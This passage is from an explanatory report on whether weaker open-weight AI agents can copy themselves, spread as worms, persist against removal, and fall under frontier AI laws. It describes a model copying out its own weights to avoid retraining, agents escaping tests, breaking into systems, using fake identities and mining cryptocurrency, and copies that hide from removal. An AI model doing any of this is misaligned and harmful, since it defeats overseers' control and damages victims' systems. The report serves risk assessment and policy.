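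The targets were very easy. Each had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences, such as intrusion detection. Each also stored login details where an intruder could reach them, which real web applications rarely do. Each had a graphics processor with enough memory to run the model, which few servers on the public internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding a suitable, vulnerable machine would probably be the main obstacle outside a laboratory. Their agents did not have to search for one, because the prompt told them where the targets were.

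In a minority of successful runs, the agent downloaded the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from the first machine. Nobody had suggested this to the agent, which had worked out that the weights were public.

### A worm that runs on its hosts' processors

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that the CleverHans group in Toronto built with colleagues at the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow. The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the researchers did not retrain the model. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each, on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. The worm's goal was to take over as many machines as possible.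 It started with no knowledge of the network, so it had to find its own targets within it.

In an average run, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for up to seven generations. The worm also used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended.

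The figure of 20.4 counts copies of the agent, not all of which included the model. When the worm reached a machine with a suitable processor, it installed the weights and ran them there. On a weaker machine it installed only the rest of the agent, which sent its prompts to a machine that could run the model. At the start of each run, the model ran on machines outside the network, which the researchers provided to represent computers the worm had captured earlier. As the worm spread, it could gather its own computing power, which the Palisade agents could do only if their next target happened to be a suitable server.

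Other researchers had dismissed models this small as too weak for the job. Small models lose track of long tasks, repeat failed attempts and write faulty code. Guan and colleagues argue that they mostly lack information and can reason well enough once they have it. Their harness divided the attack into eight phases and gave the model one narrow job at a time. It also kept notes on each machine, supplied reference material when needed, and provided ready-made tools for work that small models tend to get wrong. In *Import AI 467*, Clark likewise attributes the result to combining open weights with a well-designed harness.

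A release test with a plain harness could badly underestimate a model, because so much depends on the harness. Even with the Toronto harness, individual attacks often failed, but the worm's copies kept returning to difficult machines until an attempt worked.

The network was much more vulnerable than a real one because the researchers planted at least one exploitable weakness on every machine and installed no active defences. They call this density of weaknesses artificial and say that the experiment did not measure whether the worm could find scarce targets or avoid monitoring. They also deliberately left out features that would have helped the worm hide. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an outside assessment, therefore rates the experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of covert operation.

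### Anthropic's TV boxes and emulated devices

The Palisade and Toronto agents both needed machines with powerful graphics processors. In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, asked whether an agent could do without them. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) concluded that small models might be months away from replicating across household devices such as smart ovens and cheap TV boxes. The conclusion was based on several experiments, each testing a different part of the process.

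In one hardware experiment, a team bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes for about $55 each, or about $825 in total. No single box had enough memory for Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model with 26 billion parameters, so the team split the model across all 15. It produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). At that speed, a 500-token reply would take more than 21 minutes. The experiment did not test whether the model could spread.

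Another experiment tested whether small models could get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware. A model with 9 billion parameters succeeded on 8 of 9 types. Small models also did better when earlier copies left them notes. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. An agent's descendants could therefore become better at replicating without any change to their weights.

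To test whether a worm could spread, the team put eight cloud machines that behaved like Android devices behind a firewall and placed a worm on one of them. The worm had to find the other machines, copy itself to them and set up a working AI model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Models stronger than GLM-5.2 could also complete the cycle, though Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the team had removed some security steps.

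Five trials are very few. Four successes out of five are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to above 95%.

GLM-5.2 also had to direct the copying from a separate server, because the devices it was spreading to were too small to run it. The models it installed on those devices must have been smaller, and switching off the server would have stopped the spread. In Toronto, by contrast, the worm could move its reasoning onto the machines it captured.

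Very small models fit on a single cheap device, but they are much less capable. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, ran a Google model with one billion parameters on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, gave it three rules and told it which three devices it could control. It followed the rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. Using a small model lets an agent reach more machines, but makes it more likely to make a mistake when it next copies itself. Saxton's test illustrates this drawback, though it is only an anecdote from one evening with one model.

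### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a small model will match GLM-5.2 on the simplified test by the end of 2026 if small models keep improving at their historical rate. A small model could do this and still be unable to spread across real devices. Zhou and Freeman say only that small replicators carrying their own weights may be possible soon afterwards.

Palisade's results from May make the forecast more believable. Qwen3.6-27B is within Anthropic's limit of 30 billion parameters, and it had already completed a full cycle, including breaking in. The rapid improvement between the two 35-billion-parameter Qwen models also supports the forecast. But the Palisade agents had powerful processors, and their instructions named the target. Repeating the eight-machine test with the best small models available at the end of the year would check the forecast directly.

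Even if a repeat succeeded, copying would still be slow. An agent that needed to generate 50,000 tokens to make one copy would take about 36 hours at the speed of the TV boxes. The team likewise expected each copy to take a day or more, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*.

### Was the test built to succeed?

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, wrote that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not demonstrate what its headline claimed. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents were explicitly told to spread, and that the researchers had deliberately left the target machines open to anyone, with no login. In his view, the experiments contained no self-replication, hacking or agency. According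 to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and The Register's Brandon Vigliarolo raised similar objections, while the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick took the study as a reminder to watch for capability thresholds.

Anthropic had already conceded part of this. Zhou and Freeman say the open access makes their figures an upper bound on real-world success, and Saxton quotes their statement that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Kurtzer is also right that GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself, since it stayed on its server throughout.

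His complaint about hacking applies to Anthropic's study but not to the others. The agents from Palisade and Toronto had to break into their targets, and although the targets were weak, the agents succeeded often enough to make the ability hard to dismiss. The instruction to spread would be a serious flaw in a study of whether models spread of their own accord. But it makes the test more realistic for the case where a person releases a worm, because that person will tell it to spread.

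Anthropic's figures are an upper bound only on what the same agents would achieve against better-protected devices. The targets were open, which made the agents look more capable than they would be on the real internet. But the harness was untuned, so somebody using the same model with a better harness could exceed these figures. The Toronto results suggest that the harness can make a large difference.

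### Ability and inclination

Air and colleagues distinguish between whether an AI system can replicate if it tries and whether it will try. Their experiments, like those from Toronto and Anthropic, measure only ability. The refusals in the Palisade runs give a little evidence about whether models will try. In first-round runs, the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model refused 62% of the time, GPT-5.4 56% and Claude Opus 4.6 10%. But the Qwen model was inconsistent, refusing nothing in the second round and 78% of the time in the third. Presenting the task differently could also get around its refusals.

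The February update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, added a scenario in which an agent has limited resources and faces persistent threats of termination. If a model copies itself under such a threat, that is evidence about its inclination to replicate as well as its ability. The report covers thirteen models, seven of them open-weight. The models whose size it lists have between 27 billion and 1,000 billion parameters. In an earlier study by four of the same researchers, summarised by Air and colleagues, more than half of the models tried to replicate when they were under operational pressure and had access to a cluster of servers.

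Pressure of this kind seems to make models much more likely to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, depending on the conditions, compared with 0.5% in the control group. However, AISI reported in December 2025 that it had seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations, although models' measured ability to self-replicate had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. Agents can also misbehave in related ways without copying themselves. Live Science describes one, from scientists linked with Alibaba, that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

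There is evidence that some models will try to replicate in contrived situations, but little evidence that they do so unprompted. An agent therefore seems less likely to escape on its own initiative than to be released by a person. This is less reassuring than it sounds for agents built on weaker models, because anyone can download the model and tell it to replicate in a one-sentence prompt.

### How the experiments compare

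The four main tests of 2026 differ most in what the agent copied and how hard it was to get into the target.

| Test | What the agent copied | State of the targets | Instruction to spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air and colleagues, Qwen models | Its own weights and harness | One easy weakness each, no defences | Yes |
| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT | The weights of a Qwen model, with a harness | One easy weakness each, no defences | Yes |
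| Guan and colleagues | Itself, with its weights where the hardware allowed | At least one planted weakness each, no active defences | Yes |
| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | A worm and a model small enough for the device | Open to anyone, no login | Yes |

The Qwen runs and the Toronto worm are the best evidence for the second premise, because in both cases the agent broke into its target and could copy its own model there. Anthropic's test adds less than its publicity suggested, and the 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 measures how well a frontier model can install a weaker one. Fudan's agent had an easier task than any of these, since it started with access to its target.

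The premise holds for badly secured machines with powerful graphics processors. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a processor that rents for one or two dollars an hour, and nobody thinks it could replace Anthropic's research staff. The premise still depends on a forecast when applied to TV boxes and smart ovens. None of the four tests required an agent to get past active defences or to search the internet for a machine it could both enter and use. Such machines are still a small fraction of the servers on the internet, and an agent that carries its own model can spread only to the ones it finds.

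## Whether weaker rogue agents would last and do serious harm

A model that can copy itself onto a badly secured server is a lasting danger only if someone or something starts the agent, its copies spread faster than people remove them, and the damage is serious enough to rank with the risks that developers already track. Any of these conditions can fail even if the others hold. An agent might be easy to start but also easy to remove, or it might do little harm even though it is nearly impossible to remove.

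### Who would start one

Such an agent is easy to start, because the weights and the harness are free to download and the agents in the replication tests needed only an instruction to spread.

It is harder to see why anyone would want to release an agent that nobody controls. A criminal who wants money has good reason to keep control, because losing it would mean losing the agent's earnings. If an agent can earn more than it costs to run, someone can operate it as a business, legal or not, and keep the profit. Such an agent isn't rogue as long as its owner can stop it.

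That leaves vandals, careless experimenters and operators who lose control, and the last may well be the most likely source of rogue agents. Criminals want networks that survive a police raid, so they have a reason to build agents that need no central server, and the Toronto worm already works that way. But an agent that can keep running after losing a server can also keep running after its owner is arrested, at which point it is rogue.

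*The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an essay otherwise doubtful about lone rogue agents, describes worms like the Toronto one as "basically bound to happen". That seems right, given how many people could try. If 100,000 people had the skill and one in 50,000 tried each year, there would be two attempts a year.

### What has happened outside tests

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is the best-known case of agents acting beyond what their developer intended. Nearly 700 agents took part, according to *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages*, a personal newsletter (Coleman, 2026). *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited. It adds that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse.

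Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute and OpenAI each disclosed further incidents on 4 August. In the institute's worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to press for the approval of malicious code in a real open-source project. Two more OpenAI models had left their tests, and one broke into a real website. Pixel Envy's *Fuck Everything, Says Anthropic, We Have Three Models Hacking Infrastructure* quotes Anthropic's count of its own incidents, which was three among 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, or about one in 47,000.

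The public count of loss-of-control incidents may be too low. Coleman reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, alleging that agents had slipped out of the company's control in over 80 test incidents, of which it had disclosed 27.

Investigators could identify the operator of each of these agents, and the operator could stop the runs, read the logs and warn the victims. The incidents are good evidence that agents will break into strangers' systems while pursuing a task, but they provide very little evidence about whether an agent could keep itself running after its operator tried to switch it off.

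As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly documented a self-sustaining rogue agent running on open weights in the wild. In October, Sourbut still classed full escape as hypothetical. Huxiu's *AI安全的漏洞，可能就在你家* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Anthropic's household-device study, stresses that the study did not show large-scale spread on the real internet.

This absence is fairly good evidence that no large population of such agents exists, since a large one would leave victims, traffic and samples for security companies to study. It is weaker evidence against a small, quiet one. Coleman reports that in November Bell Canada confirmed that an "agentic threat actor" had stolen customer data, and the company did not know who was behind it. The culprit was probably a criminal with AI tools, but an outsider cannot rule out a rogue agent.

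Coleman also reports that Google's threat researchers found attackers had, for the first time, automated both the search for software flaws and the attack that follows. Those attackers still run their own systems, but a system that needs no human help could keep running after its owner has gone, as long as it can buy or steal computing power.

### Growth against removal

Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to be slow, with a doubling time of days. Suppose, for illustration, that it starts with 100 copies and doubles every three days. If nobody removes any, the number of copies will double ten times in 30 days, reaching 100 × 2<sup>10</sup>, or about 102,000.

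Now suppose that people find and remove copies at a steady rate. Doubling every three days is the same as continuous growth of about 23.1% a day (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 3). If people remove copies at a continuous rate *r*, the number left after *t* days is

100 × e<sup>(0.231 − *r*) × *t*</sup>

A small change in *r* makes an enormous difference after a month:

| Removal rate per day | Average life of a copy | Copies after 30 days |
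|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | About 102,000 |
| 10% | 10 days | About 5,100 |
| 20% | 5 days | About 250 |
| 25% | 4 days | 57 |
| 40% | 2.5 days | Fewer than 1 |

The population grows only if the average copy lasts long enough to make more than one successor. With these numbers, a copy makes a new one every 4.3 days on average, so the population grows if copies last five days and shrinks if they last four. Responders who reached each infected machine one day sooner could therefore reverse the growth, even if the model stayed the same. Whether such agents last depends at least as much on who removes them, and how quickly, as on how capable they are.

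It also matters when removal begins. A team that can clean 30 machines a day removes 30% of a population of 100 copies, which is enough to shrink it. If there are already 200 copies, the same team removes only 15% a day and falls behind. Above about 130 copies, the team can't catch up unless it adds staff or the agent runs out of machines to infect.

Real conditions differ from this sum in ways that help both sides. Vulnerable machines are finite, so growth slows as fewer remain uninfected, and an owner who repairs a machine properly removes a future host as well as a copy. But copies on better hardware could spread faster. If the Toronto worm started each run as a single copy, its 20 or so new copies in a week mean that the number of copies doubled roughly every 1.6 days, and defenders would have had to remove about 43% of copies a day to keep that number from growing. That network was full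 of planted weaknesses, so the figure is closer to a worst case than to a forecast.

Removal rates like these could be hard to reach. Zhou and Freeman point out that a replicator on household devices has no central point to shut off, so people would have to remove it machine by machine. A single patch could stop a worm like WannaCry, which CleverHans says disrupted critical infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017, but not an adaptive worm. Clark suggests that people may need to release defensive agents onto the internet to work like white blood cells against hostile ones. Defensive agents could raise the removal rate without more staff, but somebody would have to run them and get permission to act on other people's machines.

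### What cheap devices can and cannot do

Fifteen TV boxes that together produce 0.39 tokens a second generate about 34,000 tokens a day, or perhaps 25,000 words. An agent spends most of its tokens on planning, writing commands and correcting mistakes. According to Huxiu, such a group would need 71 to 150 hours (three to six days) to set up a model on a new device, in which time it would generate between 100,000 and 210,000 tokens.

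A group that did nothing but copy itself might therefore double every three to six days at best. Tokens used for scams can't be used for spreading, so on slow hardware a group that does a lot of harm is easier to get rid of. If a group with a three-day doubling time gave half its output to fraud, its doubling time would rise to six days, and defenders would need to remove about 12% of copies a day instead of 23% to stop it from growing.

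Splitting a model across many devices also makes each copy fragile, because the group cannot work while one device is missing. Suppose owners unplug or reset each device once every 50 days on average. A group of 15 then loses a device about every three days, equivalent to a removal rate of 30% a day. With a three-day doubling time, the population would shrink even if nobody tried to stop it, unless the groups could quickly replace lost devices. A very small model that fits on one device avoids this problem but is more likely to fail at copying itself.

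Running many copies could make up for some of this. 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the same study, describes the researchers' calculation for a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) the size of Kimwolf, which infected more than two million devices, mostly cheap TV boxes and routers. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The researchers estimated that these copies would together produce 80,000 tokens a second, equal to the output of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre processors. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens a second per group, the total would be about 52,000, so the researchers presumably assumed faster groups.

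Two million household devices yield only about as much computing power as forty processors, which a criminal could rent for less than $2,000 a day at two dollars an hour each. So stealing computing power from these devices makes little sense for anyone who can pay to rent it, though it might for an agent that can't.

A botnet's greater value lies in its internet connections, which can flood a website with traffic until it fails. Criminals already do this with ordinary malware, and Kimwolf reached its size without a language model on every device. A model could add flexibility, as Huxiu argues. Conventional malware often needs new code for unfamiliar hardware, while an agent can read the error messages and try something else.

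A rogue agent could do far more on servers with good processors. One such server running a mid-sized model at 40 tokens a second would produce about a hundred times the output of the 15 boxes. But the owners of expensive processors have customers waiting to use them and tend to notice when somebody else is using them. This limits weaker rogue agents, because the machines where they could last longest are mostly the least capable ones. Neglected servers with good processors are the exception, and nobody has published a good count of them.

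### How far the comparison with invasive species holds

In a September TIME article, *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, Perrigo (2026) took the Hugging Face attack as a sign that an AI escape could be on the horizon and compared the risks to those of invasive species. The comparison shows well why timing matters. Established invaders are extremely difficult to eradicate, so the best solution is to keep them out, according to National Geographic's *Invasive species, explained*. Early action can still work after an invader arrives. When the citrus long-horned beetle turned up in a shipment of bonsai trees in the early 2000s, Washington State stopped its spread with selective felling, pesticides and public education. The state acted early, like the team with 30 machines a day that acts before the count reaches 130.

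Late eradication sometimes works too. A mass poisoning cleared the rats from Hawadax Island in Alaska, and the sea helps to keep new ones out. The internet has no such barrier, so anyone with a copy of a worm can release it again after every infected machine has been cleaned. A company's internal network is more like the island, because its staff can disconnect it, wipe every machine and restore the files from backups.

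Defenders can make millions of machines resistant overnight with a software update, which foresters cannot do for trees. This doesn't work for devices whose makers have stopped issuing updates, such as cheap TV boxes.

The analogy is least certain about evolution. According to a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, described in TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, any imperfect attempt to control AI reproduction will favour traits that help AI escape control, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. But the study concerns future systems that can evolve. A downloaded model's weights don't change when an agent copies them correctly, so the agents of 2026 have far less variation for selection to act on.

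Anthropic's agents passed notes to their successors, and a copy could also pass on a habit, such as settling only on machines that nobody checks. Suppose again that there are 100 copies, and that defenders remove 90 of them at a rate of 25% a day but the other ten, which hide better, at only 15%. The average rate is 24%, just above the 23.1% needed to shrink a uniform population. If the copies pass on their hiding habits, about 51 of the easily found kind and 114 of the better-hidden kind remain after 30 days. The total has grown to 165, and most of the survivors are hard to find. A removal effort can therefore look adequate on average, and seem to work for the first week or two, while the better-hidden copies keep multiplying.

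### The case that the harm would be serious

Fraud is the most obvious harm because an agent can commit it just by sending messages and waiting for replies. A group of 15 boxes could write about 67 replies a day, each 500 tokens long, if it did nothing else. That is enough for a few slow email scams. A rogue agent on a proper server could run thousands of such conversations. It would not need to be brilliant, since it could drop anyone who became suspicious and keep writing to the rest.

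Theft of computing power raises the victim's electricity bill and slows their computers. It can also give the agent an income without a bank account if the agent mines cryptocurrency, as the Alibaba-linked agent reported by Live Science did.

Small harms add up the longer an agent runs, and the agent can also become more dangerous over time, which an assessment of today's models alone would miss. An agent that is still running next year can download a better model from a public site, as some of Palisade's agents did with the model they already used. The new model would have to fit the same machines, but models of a given size keep improving. Huxiu reports that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters have gained about 13.7 points a year on a general index of capability, though it warns that the index does not translate directly into success at attacks. A population of weak agents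 could thus become more capable without stealing from a leading laboratory or training a model itself.

This possibility deserves more weight than the fraud. It means the harm from failing to remove agents in 2026 depends partly on which models developers release in 2027 and 2028. That harm is limited because defenders get better models at the same time, and the next open model is as useful for finding the rogue agents as for running them.

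Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much more alarming estimate in an open letter in September. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* reports his warning that, within 6 to 12 months, a swarm could be capable of taking over the entire internet using a persistent botnet. TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* describes the swarm as theoretical. That would require defeating well-defended machines as well as neglected ones. No experiment has shown a weaker model doing this, so Amodei's warning should not count as evidence about agents built on weaker models in particular.

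### The 2024 debate

The best-known argument over severity predates all of these experiments. Segerie (2024), writing with Epiphanie Gédéon on the forum LessWrong and its sister site, argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that AI safety researchers were neglecting agents that can copy themselves and adapt. They reasoned that if a processor rents for a dollar an hour, an agent that can reliably earn more than that can pay for itself and then for a copy, which does the same. Once the weights are on file-sharing networks, nobody can delete them, and a single surviving copy is enough to start again. Competition between copies would then favour the ones best at preserving themselves.

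Segerie gave a 60% probability that agents able to hide, adapt fully and resist shutdown would set off an irreversible, gradual loss of control. Segerie was much less sure about agents with incomplete abilities, conceding that early versions would probably be very dumb and that people could stop them if they became disruptive enough. Weaker rogue agents in 2026 belong in this second group.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the scenario was not very compelling. He argued that rogue agents would operate on the fringes of society, constantly evading attempts to find them. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with a tiny fraction of the computing power, and spending large sums would attract the police. Meanwhile, people would be deliberately giving millions of other AI systems access to far more sensitive work. Ngo also recalled that researchers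 had first proposed replication mainly as a convenient measure of ability, and that others had since mistaken it for a threat in itself.

Ngo's reply is persuasive about the takeover of society but less so about smaller harms. An agent that has fallen behind the frontier can still commit fraud or disable a hospital's computers if it can get past the defences of the particular machines it attacks, and some of those defences are years out of date.

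Sceptics in the discussion added that crime might be hard to prevent but that payments for computing power should be fairly easy to block. Others doubted this, because people could already rent powerful processors in many countries with minimal identity checks, and an agent could hire humans to buy them. One participant thought that rogue agents of roughly human ability, split into dozens or hundreds of independent cells, might survive even a determined worldwide effort to shut them down, but did not claim that survival alone would let them do significant damage. Blocking payments also would not stop agents running on stolen machines. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that firms would undercut a lone agent in honest work, and that cartels and hostile intelligence agencies would undercut it in crime. This is a strong objection if the agent has to rent its computing power, but a worm uses stolen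 machines and so can survive on an income that no business would accept.

While laboratories advance at full speed, rogue agents fall further behind and matter less. If the laboratories slowed down for safety, rogue agents that could improve themselves would not, and they might catch up. One objection was that a world able to coordinate on a slowdown could also coordinate on holding back rogue agents. The response was that this would reduce the risk but not remove it, because cutting rogue agents off completely might be considerably harder than slowing down. On this view, powerful rogue AI might make a serious attempt at slowing down 20% less likely to work.

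Laboratory chiefs now openly back a slowdown, so this exchange is no longer hypothetical. It applies to weaker agents only indirectly, because they cannot train better models and so will not overtake a laboratory that pauses. They depend on the models others release. If the leading laboratories held back while open-weight developers carried on, the models available to rogue agents would keep improving, and the defenders' lead over them would shrink. A slowdown that also covered open releases, or that still let defenders use the strongest existing models, would largely avoid this.

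### Measured against the risks that developers track

OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sourbut says cybercrime already costs trillions of dollars a year, but considers it largely manageable. If the total were $2 trillion, rogue agents would have to increase it by a tenth to cause $200 billion of damage in a year. The experiments provide no evidence that agents confined to TV boxes and forgotten servers could do that by fraud or by stealing computing power.

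Disruption is a more plausible route to harm on that scale. WannaCry reached critical infrastructure around the world without any intelligence, and an adaptive worm in hospital networks could return after each repair. The damage would depend much more on which machines the agents reached and how long they stayed there than on how much computing power they held. Quite weak models could therefore cause severe harm, but nobody has shown that this is likely, and agents removed within days would rarely cause that much damage.

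## Which developers and models frontier AI laws reach

People are more likely to find and remove rogue agents within days if the law makes somebody responsible for looking for them. The laws that come closest to doing this are the European Union's AI Act and three American state laws, from California, New York and Illinois. All four treat loss of control over AI as a harm, but which models they cover depends mainly on how much computation was used in training. This probably excludes the open-weight models that have done best in replication tests.

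### What the four laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Anyone who trains one is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law therefore makes the company's own safety policy binding, though the company still chooses the capability thresholds.

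A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert help with a weapon such as a biological one, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. A rogue agent could easily do either of the last two. The $1 billion threshold is far lower than the one in OpenAI's own definition of severe harm, but the "single incident" requirement could still exclude damage that builds up slowly. If a thousand copies of an agent each stole $2 million over a year, a court might not treat the thefts as one incident.

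The duty to report is narrower. Loss of control is a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. Without death or injury, an incident qualifies only if a catastrophic risk led to actual harm, or if the model deceived its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If an agent left its test environment and broke into another company without injuring anyone, its developer would probably have to report it only if the incident met the deception condition.

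New York and Illinois use almost the same definitions but require reports sooner. New York's governor signed the final version of its law in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Illinois governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year.

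The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in this category if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American figure. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists models making copies of themselves among the risks the provider should consider. The EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply, also includes self-replication as part of the risk of loss of control.

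| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>26</sup> | Over 10<sup>25</sup>, or designation by the Commission |
| Revenue line for fuller duties | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million | None |
| Loss of control covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Who reports incidents | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Frontier developers | Providers of models with systemic risk |
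| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | In stages, 2027 and 2028 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |

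In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The AI Act, in the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, uses the phrase "without undue delay", which the Code turns into fixed deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) also notes that large developers in Illinois must file a disclosure statement from January 2027 but don't have to publish a framework until January 2028.

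The state laws do little to help victims hold anyone responsible for the damage. Only the attorney general can seek penalties for safety or reporting failures, and only from large developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois. New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits under these laws, so a hospital hit by a worm there would have to sue under some other law.

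### How much computation the tested models took

A standard formula for estimating training computation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those.

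Take Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself through four countries in Palisade's test. Alibaba reported training an earlier generation, Qwen3, on 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same number for the newer model, the total is

6 × (27 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × (36 × 10<sup>12</sup>) ≈ 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup>

The table applies the same assumption to the other Qwen models. For GLM-5.2, which reached all eight machines in most of Anthropic's trials, it uses Z.ai's published figures for GLM-5, an earlier model in the series.

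| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of EU line | Share of state line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 3 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 6.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 6% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 10 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 2.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 22% | 2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 36 trillion (assumed) | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 58% | 6% |
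| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 68% | 7% |

These estimates leave out later stages such as reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), which also count towards the legal totals. Qwen3.6-27B would cross the EU threshold if those stages took about 70% as much computation as the original training, and GLM-5 would cross it at about 46%. Developers have been spending more on reinforcement learning, so either model could be over the EU threshold. Either is much less likely to be over the American threshold, because the totals would have to be about 15 times higher.

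Passing a replication test does not change a model's status under the state laws. If a developer has never trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the laws do not require it to test for replication or report an escape, even if its models copy themselves. A company that has trained a model above that threshold is a frontier developer, but it only has to report incidents involving its frontier models. California and Illinois encourage but do not require it to report incidents involving weaker models.

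California's whistleblower protections do cover weaker models. The rest of the law defines catastrophic risk in terms of frontier models, but this part uses the broader term "foundation model", which has no minimum for computation. A frontier developer therefore cannot lawfully retaliate against a safety employee who reports a catastrophic danger from one of its small open-weight models. Employees of a company that has never trained a frontier model don't get this protection.

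The California Legislature left this gap deliberately, to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". It also recognised that models behind the frontier might one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that further legislation might then be needed. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions so that they apply to models at the frontier. This review is unlikely to fill the gap. As the best models take more computation to train, the department is more likely to recommend raising the computation threshold than lowering it.

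There is a good case for basing legal thresholds on training computation, because a company can estimate it before training begins and know early whether the law will apply. Nobody has to agree on the right test or agent harness, either. But computation is a poor proxy for the danger of rogue agents built on weaker models. Smaller models usually take less computation to train, which puts them further below the threshold, yet they can run on more machines.

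### Whether the EU could designate a weaker model

Unlike the states, the EU can designate a model trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations as posing systemic risk. The Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. A worrying replication result could prompt such an alert.

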